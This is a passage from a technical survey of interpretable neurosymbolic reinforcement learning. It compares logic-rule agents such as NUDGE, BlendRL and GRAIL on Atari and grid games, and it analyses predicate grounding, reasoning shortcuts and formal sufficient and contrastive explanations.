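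### Reading weighted rules

Because the search uses only predicates that people have named, NUDGE's rules contain nothing like Jiang and Luo's uninterpretable `pred1`. (Whether the named predicates mean what their names suggest is a separate problem.) The learned policy for GetOut fits in a small table:

| Action | Condition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| jump | an enemy is close | 0.574 |
| right | the agent has the key and the door is to the right | 0.562 |
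| left | the agent lacks the key and the key is to the left | 0.315 |
| left | the agent has the key and the door is to the left | 0.296 |
| right | the agent lacks the key and the key is to the right | 0.291 |

When the conditions for jumping and for going right for the key are both fully true, the weights rank jumping higher. But these weights are much lower than the weights above 0.9 in Jiang and Luo's stacking policy. A rule with a weight of 0.291 leaves 0.709 of its slot to other candidates, which the table doesn't show.

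Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that used NUDGE's rules with every weight set to 1. These agents scored 0.51 in Loot, compared with 5.66 for agents with the trained weights and 0.57 for random play. Without the trained weights, the rules therefore describe an agent that plays Loot no better than random.

Some of the printed rules are puzzling. Two rules in 3Fishes have the same body (the other fish is bigger and is to the left), but one recommends moving down "to dodge" and the other recommends moving up "to eat". The second rule, which has the higher weight (0.601), sends the agent up to eat a fish that is too big to eat. The researchers added phrases such as "to eat" to make the rules easier to follow. These labels aren't part of the logic, so a wrong one misleads the reader but doesn't affect the agent's score. The printed rule may also contain a typing error.

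Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, turned a trained PPO network into a policy without weights. The policy is an ordered list of first-order rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. The program checks the rules in order and takes the action given by the first one whose conditions hold, so a reader can always identify the rule responsible for an action.

Garrido-Merchán tested this on a two-room puzzle with a key and a door, which has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to record the network's preferred action in each one and calculate every return exactly. A greedy procedure then built rules that reproduced those actions. With well-trained networks, six rules were enough to get the best possible return in all 15 runs, slightly higher than the networks' own returns.

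Rules copied from networks whose training had stopped early were much worse. A second stage tried edits to the rule list and kept only those that raised the return. This brought 14 of the 15 programs to the optimum with at most two edits each. The edited programs agreed with the original network only about 71% of the time, so they describe the network poorly, though each program fully describes its own behavior.

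On DoorKey, nine rules learned on an 8 × 8 grid scored 0.947 on a 6 × 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 × 16 grid. Decision trees that used absolute cell coordinates scored zero on both. The rules lose this advantage in tasks that have no objects to relate. In CartPole, a balancing task whose state is four numbers, the rule list did worse than an ordinary decision tree in all 15 runs.

### Logical Neural Networks in text games

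In *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic*, Kimura, Ono and colleagues (2021) trained a Logical Neural Network instead of searching for rules one at a time. Each unit of the network computes a weighted "and", "or" or "not" on values between 0 and 1, so that people can read the rules off the network's connections. Values of at least α count as true and values of at most 1 − α count as false, where α is a threshold of at least 0.5.

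The task was Coin-Collector, a text game in which the player moves through connected rooms to find a coin. The agent receives a written description of each room, and a parser extracts simple facts from it, such as whether there is an exit to the north. Other facts, drawn from the agent's history, record which directions it has tried and which one it came from. The 13 facts and their negations give the network 26 inputs.

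ConceptNet, a public network of word meanings, then sorts the words into classes, with "east" and "west" as directions and "coin" as money. The class determines which logical network handles the word. All four directions therefore share one network, and what the agent learns about going north also applies to going south. Each network has a layer of "and" units and one "or" unit. Training on reward adjusts the connections and adds new "and" units.

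Kimura and colleagues trained on 50 small games and tested on 50 unseen ones, in which the coin was up to five times as many steps away. They compared their agent with several others, including a plain neural network that received the same 26 inputs and one that read the text directly. The table gives the average reward on the hard version, where 1 means the agent always found the coin:

| Agent | After 100 epochs | After 200 | After 2,000 |
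|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network reading text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Neural Logic Machine, 26 facts | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Plain neural network, 26 facts | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Logical Neural Network, 26 facts | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The logical network learned far faster than the others. But the plain network eventually reached 0.97 too, so much of the gap to the text-reading agent comes from the prepared facts. These include a record of where the agent has been, which is most of what this game requires. On the easy version, every agent given the 26 facts eventually reached a perfect score.

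The learned rules are easy to follow. The agent takes any coin it finds. It goes through any exit that it has not tried and did not enter by. If it has tried every other exit, it goes back the way it came. This is the usual method for exploring a maze without getting lost, and none of the rules needs an invented predicate. Kimura and colleagues obtained the rules by keeping the connections with high weights, so the written rules could leave out weaker connections that affect some decisions.

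### Rules from a language model

In *BlendRL*, Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) replaced the search with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model wrote the predicates, the rules and the Python functions that compute the valuations. Training on reward then set the rule weights.

The researchers supplied much of the content of the rules in the prompts. For *Kangaroo*, in which the player climbs ladders to rescue a joey, the prompt already described in English when to go up, left and right, so GPT-4o mostly had to translate these sentences into logical notation. The prompt also included five example rules that NUDGE had learned for *GetOut*. With these examples, GPT-4o produced the intended rules in all ten trials for each of three games.

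Three deliberately bad examples worked equally well. With only one example, the success rate in *Seaquest* fell to 10%, and with none, it was zero in every game because the model used invalid notation. So the examples mainly taught the format, and the strategy came from the researchers who wrote the prompt. The rules are easy to read, but they express the researchers' recommendations, to which training adds the weights.

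The rules are also only half of the policy. A neural network looks at the pixels and produces its own action probabilities, and the agent mixes the two:

$$\pi(s) = \beta\,\pi^{\text{neural}}(x) + (1-\beta)\,\pi^{\text{logic}}(z)$$

Here x is the screen image, z is the list of objects and β is the blending weight, a number between 0 and 1. A second set of logical rules computes β afresh in every state. In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and must surface for oxygen, these blending rules are:

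| Condition | Favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| an enemy is close | neural network | 0.98 |
| a missile is close | neural network | 0.74 |
| a diver is visible | logic rules | 0.02 |
| oxygen is low | logic rules | 0.02 |
| the submarine is full of divers | logic rules | 1.0 |

Training could push β to 0 or 1 everywhere and leave one half unused. To discourage this, Shindo and colleagues reward the agent for a high value of

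$$R = -\beta \log \beta - (1-\beta)\log(1-\beta)$$

which is largest at β = 0.5 and zero at either extreme. *GRAIL*, which *Kangaroo* also served to test, keeps both the mixed policy and this term.

The researchers left some skills out of the action rules on purpose, to see whether the neural half would supply them. No rule covers punching monkeys in *Kangaroo*, shooting in *Seaquest* or jumping over barrels in *Donkey Kong*. The scores below put random play at 0 and a human player at 100:

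| Game | Neural PPO | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kangaroo* | 26.1 | 112.1 | 474.4 |
| *Seaquest* | 14.8 | -3.6 | 94.7 |
| *Donkey Kong* | 28.4 | 1.7 | 48.4 |

In *Seaquest*, an agent clearly needs both the neural policy and the rules. PPO agents concentrated on shooting sharks and never refilled their oxygen, because the game deducts points for surfacing without a diver. The rules cover surfacing but not shooting.

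The comparison with NUDGE is less informative than it looks because Shindo and colleagues gave NUDGE the same rules as BlendRL. It had no rule for shooting and no way to find one, so its score of -3.6 shows how BlendRL's logic half performs alone. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), NUDGE earned moderate rewards in *Seaquest* after 300,000 training steps, while BlendRL failed there and in *Kangaroo*. BlendRL's own experiments used 20 million steps, and its neural half probably needs that many.

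The 474.4 in *Kangaroo* is also hard to compare with the human score. The researchers switched off the falling coconuts, repeated the first stage and varied the starting position, while the human score is presumably for the ordinary game. PPO and NUDGE probably played the same modified version, so their scores are the better comparison.

### When β is near 1

Suppose a shark is close and β is 0.95. The mixing formula implies that, for any action a,

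$$|\pi(a) - \pi^{\text{neural}}(a)| = (1-\beta)\,|\pi^{\text{logic}}(a) - \pi^{\text{neural}}(a)| \le 1-\beta$$

If the neural network alone chose the action, no action's probability would therefore change by more than 5 percentage points. The action rules are still readable and may even recommend the action that the agent takes, but they are not the reason the agent takes it, so an explanation that cites them would be unfaithful.

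The blending rules show that the network has control because an enemy is close, and a person can check whether that is sensible. But they don't show why the network fired instead of turning away. By design, the network has control at dangerous moments, which are often the ones a person would want explained.

For example, when oxygen is low and a shark is near, the blending rules give the network a weight of 0.98 and the action rules 0.02, so whether the submarine surfaces depends mostly on the network's response to the pixels. Someone reading the action rules would expect it to surface, because they include going up when oxygen is low.

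Shindo and colleagues observed a related problem in their case study. BlendRL can show which inputs mattered to each half. When the neural half was in control, the logic half still produced a tidy explanation, but it could leave out the monkey next to the player. The researchers display both explanations, weighted by β, so people can at least see when to distrust the rules.

How often this matters depends on the game and the stage of training. In *Seaquest*, more enemies appear as the score rises, and the trained agent shifted from mostly using logic to mostly using the network, so it became less readable as it succeeded. The agent still needs the rules in calmer states. When Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies from *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest* and the barrels from *Donkey Kong*, PPO scored zero in all three, while BlendRL averaged 187, 113 and 263, with a spread of more than 100 points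 in each game.

A readable choice of β may also improve performance. When the researchers replaced the blending rules with a neural network, returns fell from 186 to 91.6 in *Kangaroo* and from 39.9 to 17.8 in *Seaquest* (on a different scale from the scores above). The neural version also tended to rely on one half.

### Rules that choose between skills

Many of the same researchers argue in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) that rules for individual joystick movements become too complicated to read. In their system, NEXUS, rules instead choose a skill and a neural network carries it out. A language model drafts the rules from the game's manual, along with a separate reward function to train each skill.

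For *Seaquest*, the rules are a short piece of code. If oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, the agent surfaces. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close, rescues a diver if one is available, and looks for a fight if neither is true. Only one rule can apply at a time, so a person can trace every choice of skill to a single condition. In BlendRL, by contrast, the rules' influence rises and falls with β.

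Emunds and colleagues count 4 rules with 4 conditions for NEXUS, and 16 rules with 46 conditions for NUDGE in the same game. The average decision takes 3 checks with NEXUS and about 24 with NUDGE. But the researchers acknowledge that NUDGE's rules cover movements, while NEXUS leaves steering and aiming to networks that they did not include in the count. They have not yet tested whether people understand the agent better.

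In a second version, several conditions can hold at once, and a trained network picks among the permitted skills. The rules exclude some skills but don't explain the final choice, so a small part of BlendRL's problem returns. Both versions rescued more divers than ordinary neural agents, which mostly shot at enemies for points. Language models still make mistakes when writing the rules, and Emunds and colleagues expect people to check the generated code and correct its thresholds, priorities and rewards.

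*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) replaces formal rules with notes in ordinary language. After each game of Minesweeper, Frozen Lake or Sokoban, a language model revises its description of the game's rules and its playbook of strategies. Anyone can read these notes, but they are weaker evidence of why the agent made a move than logical rules are, because a language model can misread its notes or depart from them, whereas a logical rule produces its conclusion by a fixed procedure.

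### Rules that only guide training

Some recent methods use logical rules to speed up learning and then leave the decisions to a neural network. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* offers two ways to do this. The first changes the probabilities from which the agent picks its actions during training. If the rules recommend an action, the program multiplies its probability by

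$$1 + \lambda\varepsilon_t$$

and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. λ, at most 1, expresses how far the designer trusts the rules, and ε falls to zero during training. With five equally likely actions, one recommendation and λ and ε both at 1, that action's probability rises from 20% to 33%. The second method adds a term to the training objective that pulls the network towards the rules, and its influence also fades to zero.

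The rules came from easy versions of each task and were often incomplete. For example, in a task where the agent had to deliver coffee and mail, the rules covered only the coffee. The rules still helped. In the hardest DoorKey setting, a 16 × 16 grid with four keys, only the agent with adjusted probabilities came close to the best possible return. In the coffee and mail task, the agent with the extra training term ended with the highest return.

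In the main experiments, the rules' influence fades completely by the end of training, so deleting them then would not change the agent's behavior. The rules show what the researchers encouraged early on, but not whether the network kept to them, improved on them or abandoned them. Keeping a little of their influence to the end helped slightly in several of the hardest tasks.

Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used similar rules with DQN, a neural method that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The rules make recommended actions more likely when the agent explores at random, and raise those actions' estimated values when it doesn't. On an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid with four keys, the agent's return was more than twice that of plain DQN, with about 5% more computing time. Adjusting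 only the values worked nearly as well, while changing only the random exploration helped less.

In these DoorKey experiments, ε never fell below 0.3, so the rules kept some influence throughout training. When the researchers let ε fall further and faster, performance dropped considerably. Trusting the rules almost completely also hurt performance, because they came from a small grid with a single key and did not fully fit the larger task.

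## Whether predicates mean what their names say

These rules contain predicate names such as `closeby` and `left_of`, but the names have no effect on the agent. If a programmer replaced `closeby` with `far_away` throughout the program, the agent would play as before. Its behavior depends on the valuation function behind each name, which computes how true each fact is. A readable rule is misleading if that function responds to something other than what the name suggests.

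Symbol grounding means connecting symbols to what they are supposed to stand for. In a logic policy, a predicate is well grounded if its valuation is high when the named relation holds in the game and low when it doesn't. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses Stevan Harnad's distinction between discrimination and identification. A program that labels every horse "cat" and every cat "horse" discriminates perfectly between them but identifies neither.

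### Inside a valuation function

In *Seaquest*, one of BlendRL's example rules sends the submarine up if the oxygen is empty. Shindo and colleagues suggest computing the valuation of `is_empty` from the oxygen level x, which runs from 0 to 100:

$$v(x) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{x-\alpha}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here α is the level at which the valuation is 0.5, and γ controls how gradually it changes. With α = 20 and γ = −5, the valuation is 0.98 for an empty tank and 0.02 at a level of 40. With γ = 5, the valuation is 0.02 for an empty tank and almost 1 for a full one, so `is_empty` would mean that there is plenty of oxygen, although the rule would look the same.

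Some of the printed functions that GPT-4o wrote for BlendRL don't match their names. The function for `full_divers` applies the sigmoid to 1/(6 − n), where n is the number of divers aboard. This gives 0.54 with no divers, 0.73 with five and 1 with six. The function for `_close_by` applies the sigmoid to the distance itself, so it returns 0.5 when the objects touch and higher values as they move apart. If the distance is in pixels, it exceeds 0.99 at five pixels or more.

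The software behind the published scores may differ from this printed code. But heatmaps in *GRAIL* show a similar problem in *Seaquest*, where BlendRL's hand-written function for whether an enemy is close returns nearly the same value everywhere. With such a function, the enemy's distance would hardly affect when the neural network takes control.

### One name in three games

A function that is correct for one game can be wrong for another. *GRAIL* illustrates this with "left of". In *Kangaroo*, being left of a ladder matters only if the player and the ladder are on the same platform, because walking towards a ladder on another platform achieves nothing. In *Seaquest*, the submarine moves freely, so being left of a diver depends only on horizontal position. In *Skiing*, the player has to steer before reaching the next pair of flags, and "left of" is judged from the midpoint between them.

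Designers can put an extra condition in the rule or in the function. BlendRL does both in *Kangaroo*. Its rule for going right contains a separate `same_floor` atom, and the printed function for `left_of` also checks the floor. If only the function checked it, the rule would read "go right if you are left of a ladder", and a reader could not discover the floor condition from the rule.

### Why reward does not settle the meaning

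Writing these functions by hand for every game is laborious, so an obvious alternative is to learn them from reward. Suppose an agent learns both its rules and its valuation functions in *Kangaroo*. It could end up with either of these policies:

```
% Policy A
right(P) :- left_of(P, L).
left(P)  :- right_of(P, L).

% Policy B
right(P) :- right_of(P, L).
left(P)  :- left_of(P, L).
```

Suppose the functions behind `left_of` and `right_of` match their names in policy A, while policy B swaps the two functions and also swaps the two names in its rules. Both policies give every action the same probability in every state, so they earn the same reward, and training on reward cannot favor A over B.

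Policy B looks wrong, but other errors can leave the rules looking sensible. BlendRL multiplies the valuations in a rule's body, so only their product affects the action. If the learned functions for `left_of`, `right_of` and `on_ladder` all came to check for the same floor as well, `same_floor` could return 1 everywhere without changing the agent's play. The rules would still list `same_floor` as a condition, even though it no longer tested anything.

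Marconato and colleagues call such errors reasoning shortcuts. In their example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A model trained only on correct decisions to stop or go can label pedestrians as red lights and still make the right decision every time. This becomes dangerous if someone adds a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, because the model doesn't recognise the people in the road as pedestrians.

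In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) counted how many wrong meanings a task allows. Their agents moved around a grid containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. Each agent had a formal description of its task, but had to learn from rewards what the symbols in the description referred to. (These symbols describe the task, not the policy, but the difficulty is the same.)

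One example task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. Those three names can be swapped in six ways without changing any reward. The gem and the empty cell don't matter to the task, so each can have either of their two names, which gives four combinations. So 24 of the 3,125 possible assignments of names fit the rewards perfectly, but only one is correct.

The average over the actual tasks was about 27 when the agents only had to visit things, and 6 when they also had to avoid some. More experience can't reduce these numbers, because they follow from the task itself. When the agents received their coordinates instead of images, they still earned almost as much reward as agents that knew the correct meanings from the start.

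According to Marconato and colleagues, such swaps are harmless while the agent keeps to one task, but can cause failures when it reuses its symbols in another. They also warn that a system can have far more wrong solutions when it learns its rules and predicates together than when its rules are fixed.

### Learning from a language model's approximation

*GRAIL* keeps the rules fixed at first and learns the valuation functions. Each spatial predicate gets a small neural network that receives only the position of one object, usually the player, relative to another:

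$$v\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{W},\ \frac{y_1-y_2}{H}\right)$$

W and H are the width and height of the screen, so both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Nobody can tell what the network does by reading its roughly 2,300 parameters, but because it has only two inputs, a single heatmap can show its output for every pair of inputs.

A language model, either Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o, writes a rough version of each function in Python, called a proxy. During training, the program compares the learned value v with the proxy's value g at 2,401 relative positions, arranged in a 49 × 49 grid. The alignment loss is the average over these positions and over all predicates of

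$$-g \log v - (1-g)\log(1-v)$$

Where the proxy gives 0.9, a learned value of 0.9 costs 0.33 and a learned value of 0.1 costs 2.08. The full training objective, which the program minimises, is

$$L = L_{\text{BlendRL}} + c\left(1-\gamma\,\frac{t}{T}\right)L_{\text{align}}$$

where t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps and c sets the strength of the alignment. With γ = 1, the proxy's influence fades to zero by the end of training. With γ = 0, it stays constant.

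Training everything at once would be circular, because the agent can't learn which rules are useful until it has learned what their predicates mean, and the predicates receive feedback only through the rules. The researchers therefore split training into two stages. In the first, which lasted 10 million steps, they removed the enemies, switched off the neural half of the policy, fixed the rule weights and rewarded only major achievements, such as reaching the joey. In the second, they froze the valuation functions, restored the enemies and trained the neural policy and the blending module for 60 million steps.

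These are the average returns from the first stage, over three training runs:

| Valuation functions | *Kangaroo* | *Seaquest* |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3683 | 983 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1280 | 953 |
| GPT-4o's proxies, unchanged | 1112 | 783 |
| Claude's proxies, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned with GPT-4o's proxies | 3540 | 874 |
| Learned with Claude's proxies | 3625 | 981 |

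In *Kangaroo*, neither reward nor a proxy alone was enough, but combining them nearly matched the experts' functions. GPT-4o's version of "left of the ladder" covered too little height, while Claude's covered nearly the full height of the screen and cut off too sharply to the side. Training on reward corrected both versions.

In *Seaquest*, functions learned from reward alone did almost as well as those written by experts, so the return is weak evidence that the predicates have their intended meanings. In *Skiing*, training improved on Claude's proxies (from −5388 to −5021) but not on GPT-4o's (from −5171 to −5253). The functions learned with Claude's proxies extended diagonally above each flag, which makes sense because the player comes downhill and has to steer early.

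### Errors that remain after alignment

The proxy makes a complete swap of left and right unlikely, which *GRAIL* presents as a main reason for using it. However, the fixed rules already discourage such a swap. They tie `left_of` to going right, so an agent with swapped functions would walk away from every ladder and earn little reward.

Partial errors are harder to prevent. In some *Kangaroo* agents with reasonable returns, the predicate for being left of a ladder also responded to an unrelated ladder on another platform. The predicate for being on a ladder was biased towards the top platform, even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top is rewarded so highly. A person who read the rule "go up if the player is on the ladder" would misunderstand when these agents try to climb.

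The researchers found that such errors typically arise when c is too low. But closer agreement with the proxies doesn't solve the problem, because in *Kangaroo* the agents had to depart from them to play well, and reached more goals as their alignment loss rose. The loss rises whether a function learns to take platforms into account or starts responding to the wrong ladder, so someone has to look at the heatmaps to tell which has happened. The published heatmaps of successful *Kangaroo* predicates come from the best of the three runs.

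The second stage showed a separate trade-off, between points and goals. In *Kangaroo*, the agent trained with Claude's proxies had the highest return, 8155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for the agent with expert functions. In *Seaquest*, the agent with expert functions had the highest return, 4706, but completed no rescues, while the agent with functions learned with GPT-4o's proxies completed 1.05 per game. A high return therefore doesn't show that an agent is pursuing the intended goal, and it is even weaker evidence about what the agent's predicates mean.

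A more direct check is to label some game states by hand and compare the labels with the valuations. Marconato and colleagues explain that if two names are swapped, this comparison reveals the swap and someone can rename the predicates. Renaming can't help if one predicate has merged two different situations, such as ladders on different platforms. They also caution against relying on language models for correct concepts, since they sometimes produce poorly grounded symbols that still solve the task.

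### Using human gaze

Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, used records of where a person looked while playing. Their method, also called GRAIL but unrelated to the one above, learns by imitating the person's moves instead of from reward. One neural network estimates the truth of each fact from the screen image, and another predicts where a person would look. The program then multiplies each fact's estimated truth value by a gaze score, which depends on how much of the predicted gaze falls on the objects involved.

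For a fact about two objects with gaze shares s₁ and s₂, the score is 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂). Suppose an enemy is clearly close to the player, with a valuation of 0.95. If 30% of the gaze falls on the player and 10% on the enemy, the score is 0.37 and the valuation drops to 0.35. A low value for "close" can therefore mean that the enemy is far away or that a person would probably not be looking at it.

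So gaze affects which facts count, but their meaning comes from the hand-defined predicates and the training images, which were labeled using OCAtari. Gaze raised the game score from 2519 to 6308 in *Asterix* and from 24.6 to 30.0 in *Freeway*. The gain in *Seaquest*, from 454 to 502, was small compared with the spread between games. The experiments didn't measure whether the facts became more accurate.

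### When the object list is wrong

A well-grounded predicate still gives wrong answers if the object list is wrong. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, built agents that had to find the objects in the pixels. The agents' policies were if-then rules about measured relations such as distance and speed, without the variables of first-order logic. In *Skiing*, the detector labelled many trees as the player, so a rule about the player's position could be using a tree's position.

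The best set of rules for *Boxing* averaged 91.2 with correct object lists, while the best set with detected objects averaged 51.8. In *Pong*, the corresponding scores were 15.0 and 14.4, but the score for rules extracted from a smaller network fell from 10.6 to −3.8. The *Pong* detector often missed the ball, and the program fills in zeros for missing objects, so a condition such as "the ball is less than 5 units away" could hold because the detector had not found the ball.

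Most of the other Atari experiments avoided this problem. *GRAIL* read its object lists from the game's memory. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which introduced the design that Grandien and colleagues implemented, took its lists for nine games from OCAtari. BlendRL also took its lists from OCAtari. Prabhakar and colleagues estimated facts from pixels, but needed OCAtari's labels to train their network.

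Shindo and colleagues tested how much BlendRL depends on complete object lists by randomly hiding objects from trained agents, with probabilities from 10% to 50%. Returns fell considerably. If a nearby monkey is missing from the list, the predicate `nothing_around` can be evaluated as true, and the agent may follow its climbing rules when it should defend itself. In that case, the agent applies the rule "use the logic policy if nothing is around" correctly, but relies on a false fact.

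## Which facts a decision needed

Delfosse and colleagues argue that the logic agents before NUDGE were interpretable but not explainable. They hold that an explanation of an action must vary with the state, whereas a rule set is the same in every state. Earlier logic agents returned an action without a score for each input, so they could not provide such an explanation. In a comparison of four systems, Delfosse and colleagues mark only NUDGE as both interpretable and explainable. They mark Jiang and Luo's agent and the text-game agent of Kimura and colleagues as interpretable only.

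An agent that gives no scores can still explain an action by reporting which rules it applied to which facts. The rules stay fixed, but this report changes from state to state, as an explanation of a single action should. NUDGE computes scores from gradients, and someone could compute the same kind of score for Jiang and Luo's earlier agent, because its deduction is also differentiable. The claim therefore holds for graded importance, which a list of rules doesn't provide, but not for explanation in general.

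### Proof traces

A proof trace records which rules fired, and on which facts, to produce an action. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (2019), which deals with a rule language for databases, represents such a record as a proof tree. The conclusion is at the top, the starting facts are at the bottom, and each derived fact sits above the facts that satisfied the body of its rule. For Jiang and Luo's stacking agent, with b on a and c on the floor, the printed rules give this tree:

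```
move(c, b)
    pred3(b)
        on(b, a)
        pred1(a, b)    from on(a, floor), top(b)
    pred4(c, b)
        pred2(c)       from on(c, floor), isFloor(floor)
        pred1(b, c)    from on(b, a), top(c)
```

If c were on a and b were the loose block, the tree would instead lead to `move(b, c)` and contain `on(c, a)` and `on(b, floor)`. The trace therefore meets the requirement that an explanation vary with the state.

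A tree doesn't always narrow down the facts. This one uses all six starting facts. Trees also exist only for moves that the rules support. Jiang and Luo's decoder gives about a quarter of the probability in this state to other moves, which have no tree.

A trace lists the facts the agent used. It doesn't show whether the agent needed all of them, or whether something outside the trace also had to be true.

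### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Two stricter notions settle this. Let F be the set of facts that the policy can check, $s_i$ the truth value of fact i in the present state s, and π(s) the action. For a policy that gives probabilities, take π(s) to be the most probable action. A set S of facts is sufficient if every state that agrees with the present one on S leads to the same action:

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = s_i\Big) \rightarrow \pi(x) = \pi(s)$$

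A sufficient reason is a sufficient set from which no fact can be removed. It may include both true and false facts. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) traces the definition to work from 2018 and 2019, where it is called a "prime implicant" or an "abductive explanation". The paper also notes that one decision may have several sufficient reasons of different sizes.

A contrastive reason is a set C that is just large enough to change the action while everything outside it stays the same:

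$$\exists x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin C} x_i = s_i\Big) \land \pi(x) \neq \pi(s)$$

Again, C must not contain a smaller set that would be enough. If the inputs are numbers instead of true-or-false facts, the result also depends on how they are changed. Moving a distant enemy further away won't make the agent jump, but moving it closer may. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) therefore describes the decision as guaranteed to change if someone alters the set "properly".

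### An example with priorities

Suppose an agent in GetOut jumps if an enemy is close. Otherwise, it goes right if it holds no key and the key is to the right. If neither rule applies, it stays idle. (NUDGE itself uses learned weights instead of strict priorities.) At the moment no enemy is close, the agent holds no key, and the key is to the right. The first row of the table is the present state, and each of the others changes one fact:

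| Enemy close | Key held | Key to the right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | right |
| yes | no | yes | jump |
| no | yes | yes | idle |
| no | no | no | idle |

The proof trace for `right` lists two facts, that the agent holds no key and that the key is to the right. These two are not sufficient, because the agent would jump if an enemy were close, so the only sufficient reason also includes the absence of a close enemy. Each of the three facts is also a contrastive reason on its own.

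If an enemy comes close, the trace for `jump` lists only that fact, which is sufficient by itself. So a trace can be complete for the first rule and incomplete for every rule below it. This affects Garrido-Merchán's Prolog programs, even though a reader can always find the rule that produced the action. In the program with nine rules, an action from the last rule also depends on the failure of the eight before it.

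A list can also make some of the fired rule's own conditions unnecessary. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives this example:

```
if x1 and x3            then 1
else if x2, x4 and x6   then 0
else if not x1, and x3  then 1
else if x4 and x6       then 0
else if neither x1, x3  then 1
else if x6              then 0
else                         1
```

Let x2, x4 and x6 be true and the other inputs false. The second line fires and gives 0. Its three conditions are not sufficient for that result, because the first line would fire instead if x1 and x3 were also true. If x3 stays false, however, x4 and x6 are enough, because the fourth line gives 0 even when x2 is false.

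Marques-Silva calls x2 irrelevant here, which is true only once x3 is fixed. If x1 stays false and x3 is free to change, x2 has to stay true to keep the third line from firing. The decision therefore has at least two sufficient reasons, the inputs (x3, x4, x6) and the inputs (x1, x2, x4, x6). A person who is given only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion about x2.

### When several rules or objects support the same action

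A fact can matter to a decision even if the action would have been the same without it, because other facts may be enough to produce that action. People often test whether a fact mattered by checking if the action changes without it, and the test fails in these cases. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) describes a list that returns "minus" if x1 and x2 are both 1, otherwise "plus" if x3 is not 1, and otherwise "minus". When every input is 1, the first rule fires and the trace shows x1 and x2. But x3 = 1 is also sufficient for "minus", because the list can return "plus" only when x3 is not 1.

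Changing any one input leaves the answer at "minus", so none of the inputs would matter under the usual test. The contrastive reasons are x3 together with x1, and x3 together with x2. In general, changing the facts in a contrastive reason must invalidate every sufficient reason, so it shares at least one fact with each of them. A program can therefore compute either kind of reason from a full list of the other.

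A less obvious case comes from GetOut, where NUDGE has two rules for going right, one to reach the key and one to reach the door. Suppose the key and the door are both to the right, no enemy is close, and the agent has no key. The trace lists the fact that the agent has no key, but the agent would have gone right even with the key, because the door rule would have applied. The other three facts therefore form a sufficient set.

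Variables have the same effect within a single rule. If two of the five enemies in the larger GetOut are close, the rule for jumping holds for either one. There are two proof trees and two sufficient reasons, each naming one enemy, and the only contrastive reason is that both enemies move away. A program that reports one tree picks an enemy more or less arbitrarily. Jiang and Luo's deduction keeps only the largest value, so it would drop an enemy with a closeness of 0.85 if another had 0.90. "Some enemy is close" would be shorter and less misleading, but it contains a variable and is not one of the facts in the trace.

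*The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2023) studies how hard it is to decide whether a given set of facts supports a conclusion through some proof tree. When the rules are fixed, the problem is in NP, so a program can check a proposed proof efficiently even if finding one takes a long time.

### Facts that matter by being absent

Absent facts are easy to overlook because there are so many of them. When there are five enemies and all are far away, the trace for going right still lists two facts, but the sufficient reason lists seven because it must include, for each enemy, the fact that it is not close. Even those seven facts are sufficient only if the object list includes every enemy.

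In a language without negation, such as Jiang and Luo's, a rule's body can't require that a fact be absent. The absence can still affect the policy by keeping the probability of a competing action low. When their cliff-walking agent goes right, the trace contains only its position and row. But the move is almost certain only because the agent is not yet in the last column, where the rule for going down competes with it.

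The sufficient reason misses this too. In the last column, going right is still barely more probable than going down, so the definition treats the action as unchanged. All-or-nothing reasons can therefore hide large changes in a policy's action probabilities.

### Many weak rules

When several rules support one action, NUDGE merges the resulting valuations $v_1, \dots, v_n$ with a smooth version of the maximum:

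$$\text{val}(a) = \gamma \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{v_i/\gamma}$$

where γ controls the smoothing. Suppose γ is 0.1, three rules support going right with a valuation of 0.45 each, and one rule supports jumping with 0.55. The merged value for going right is 0.56, so it narrowly wins. If one of the three rules stops applying, the value drops to 0.52 and jumping wins.

Three rules together account for going right here, so the sufficient reason has to include the facts behind all three, as well as whatever keeps the value for jumping from rising. A person who looked only at the strongest rule would expect the agent to jump.

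NUDGE then turns the merged values into probabilities with a softmax. Under the formula as printed, an action with a value of 1 gets a probability of only 48% if the other three actions have values of 0. A sufficient reason for such an agent determines which action is most likely, but it determines which action the agent takes only if the agent always takes the most likely one.

### When reading the rule is enough

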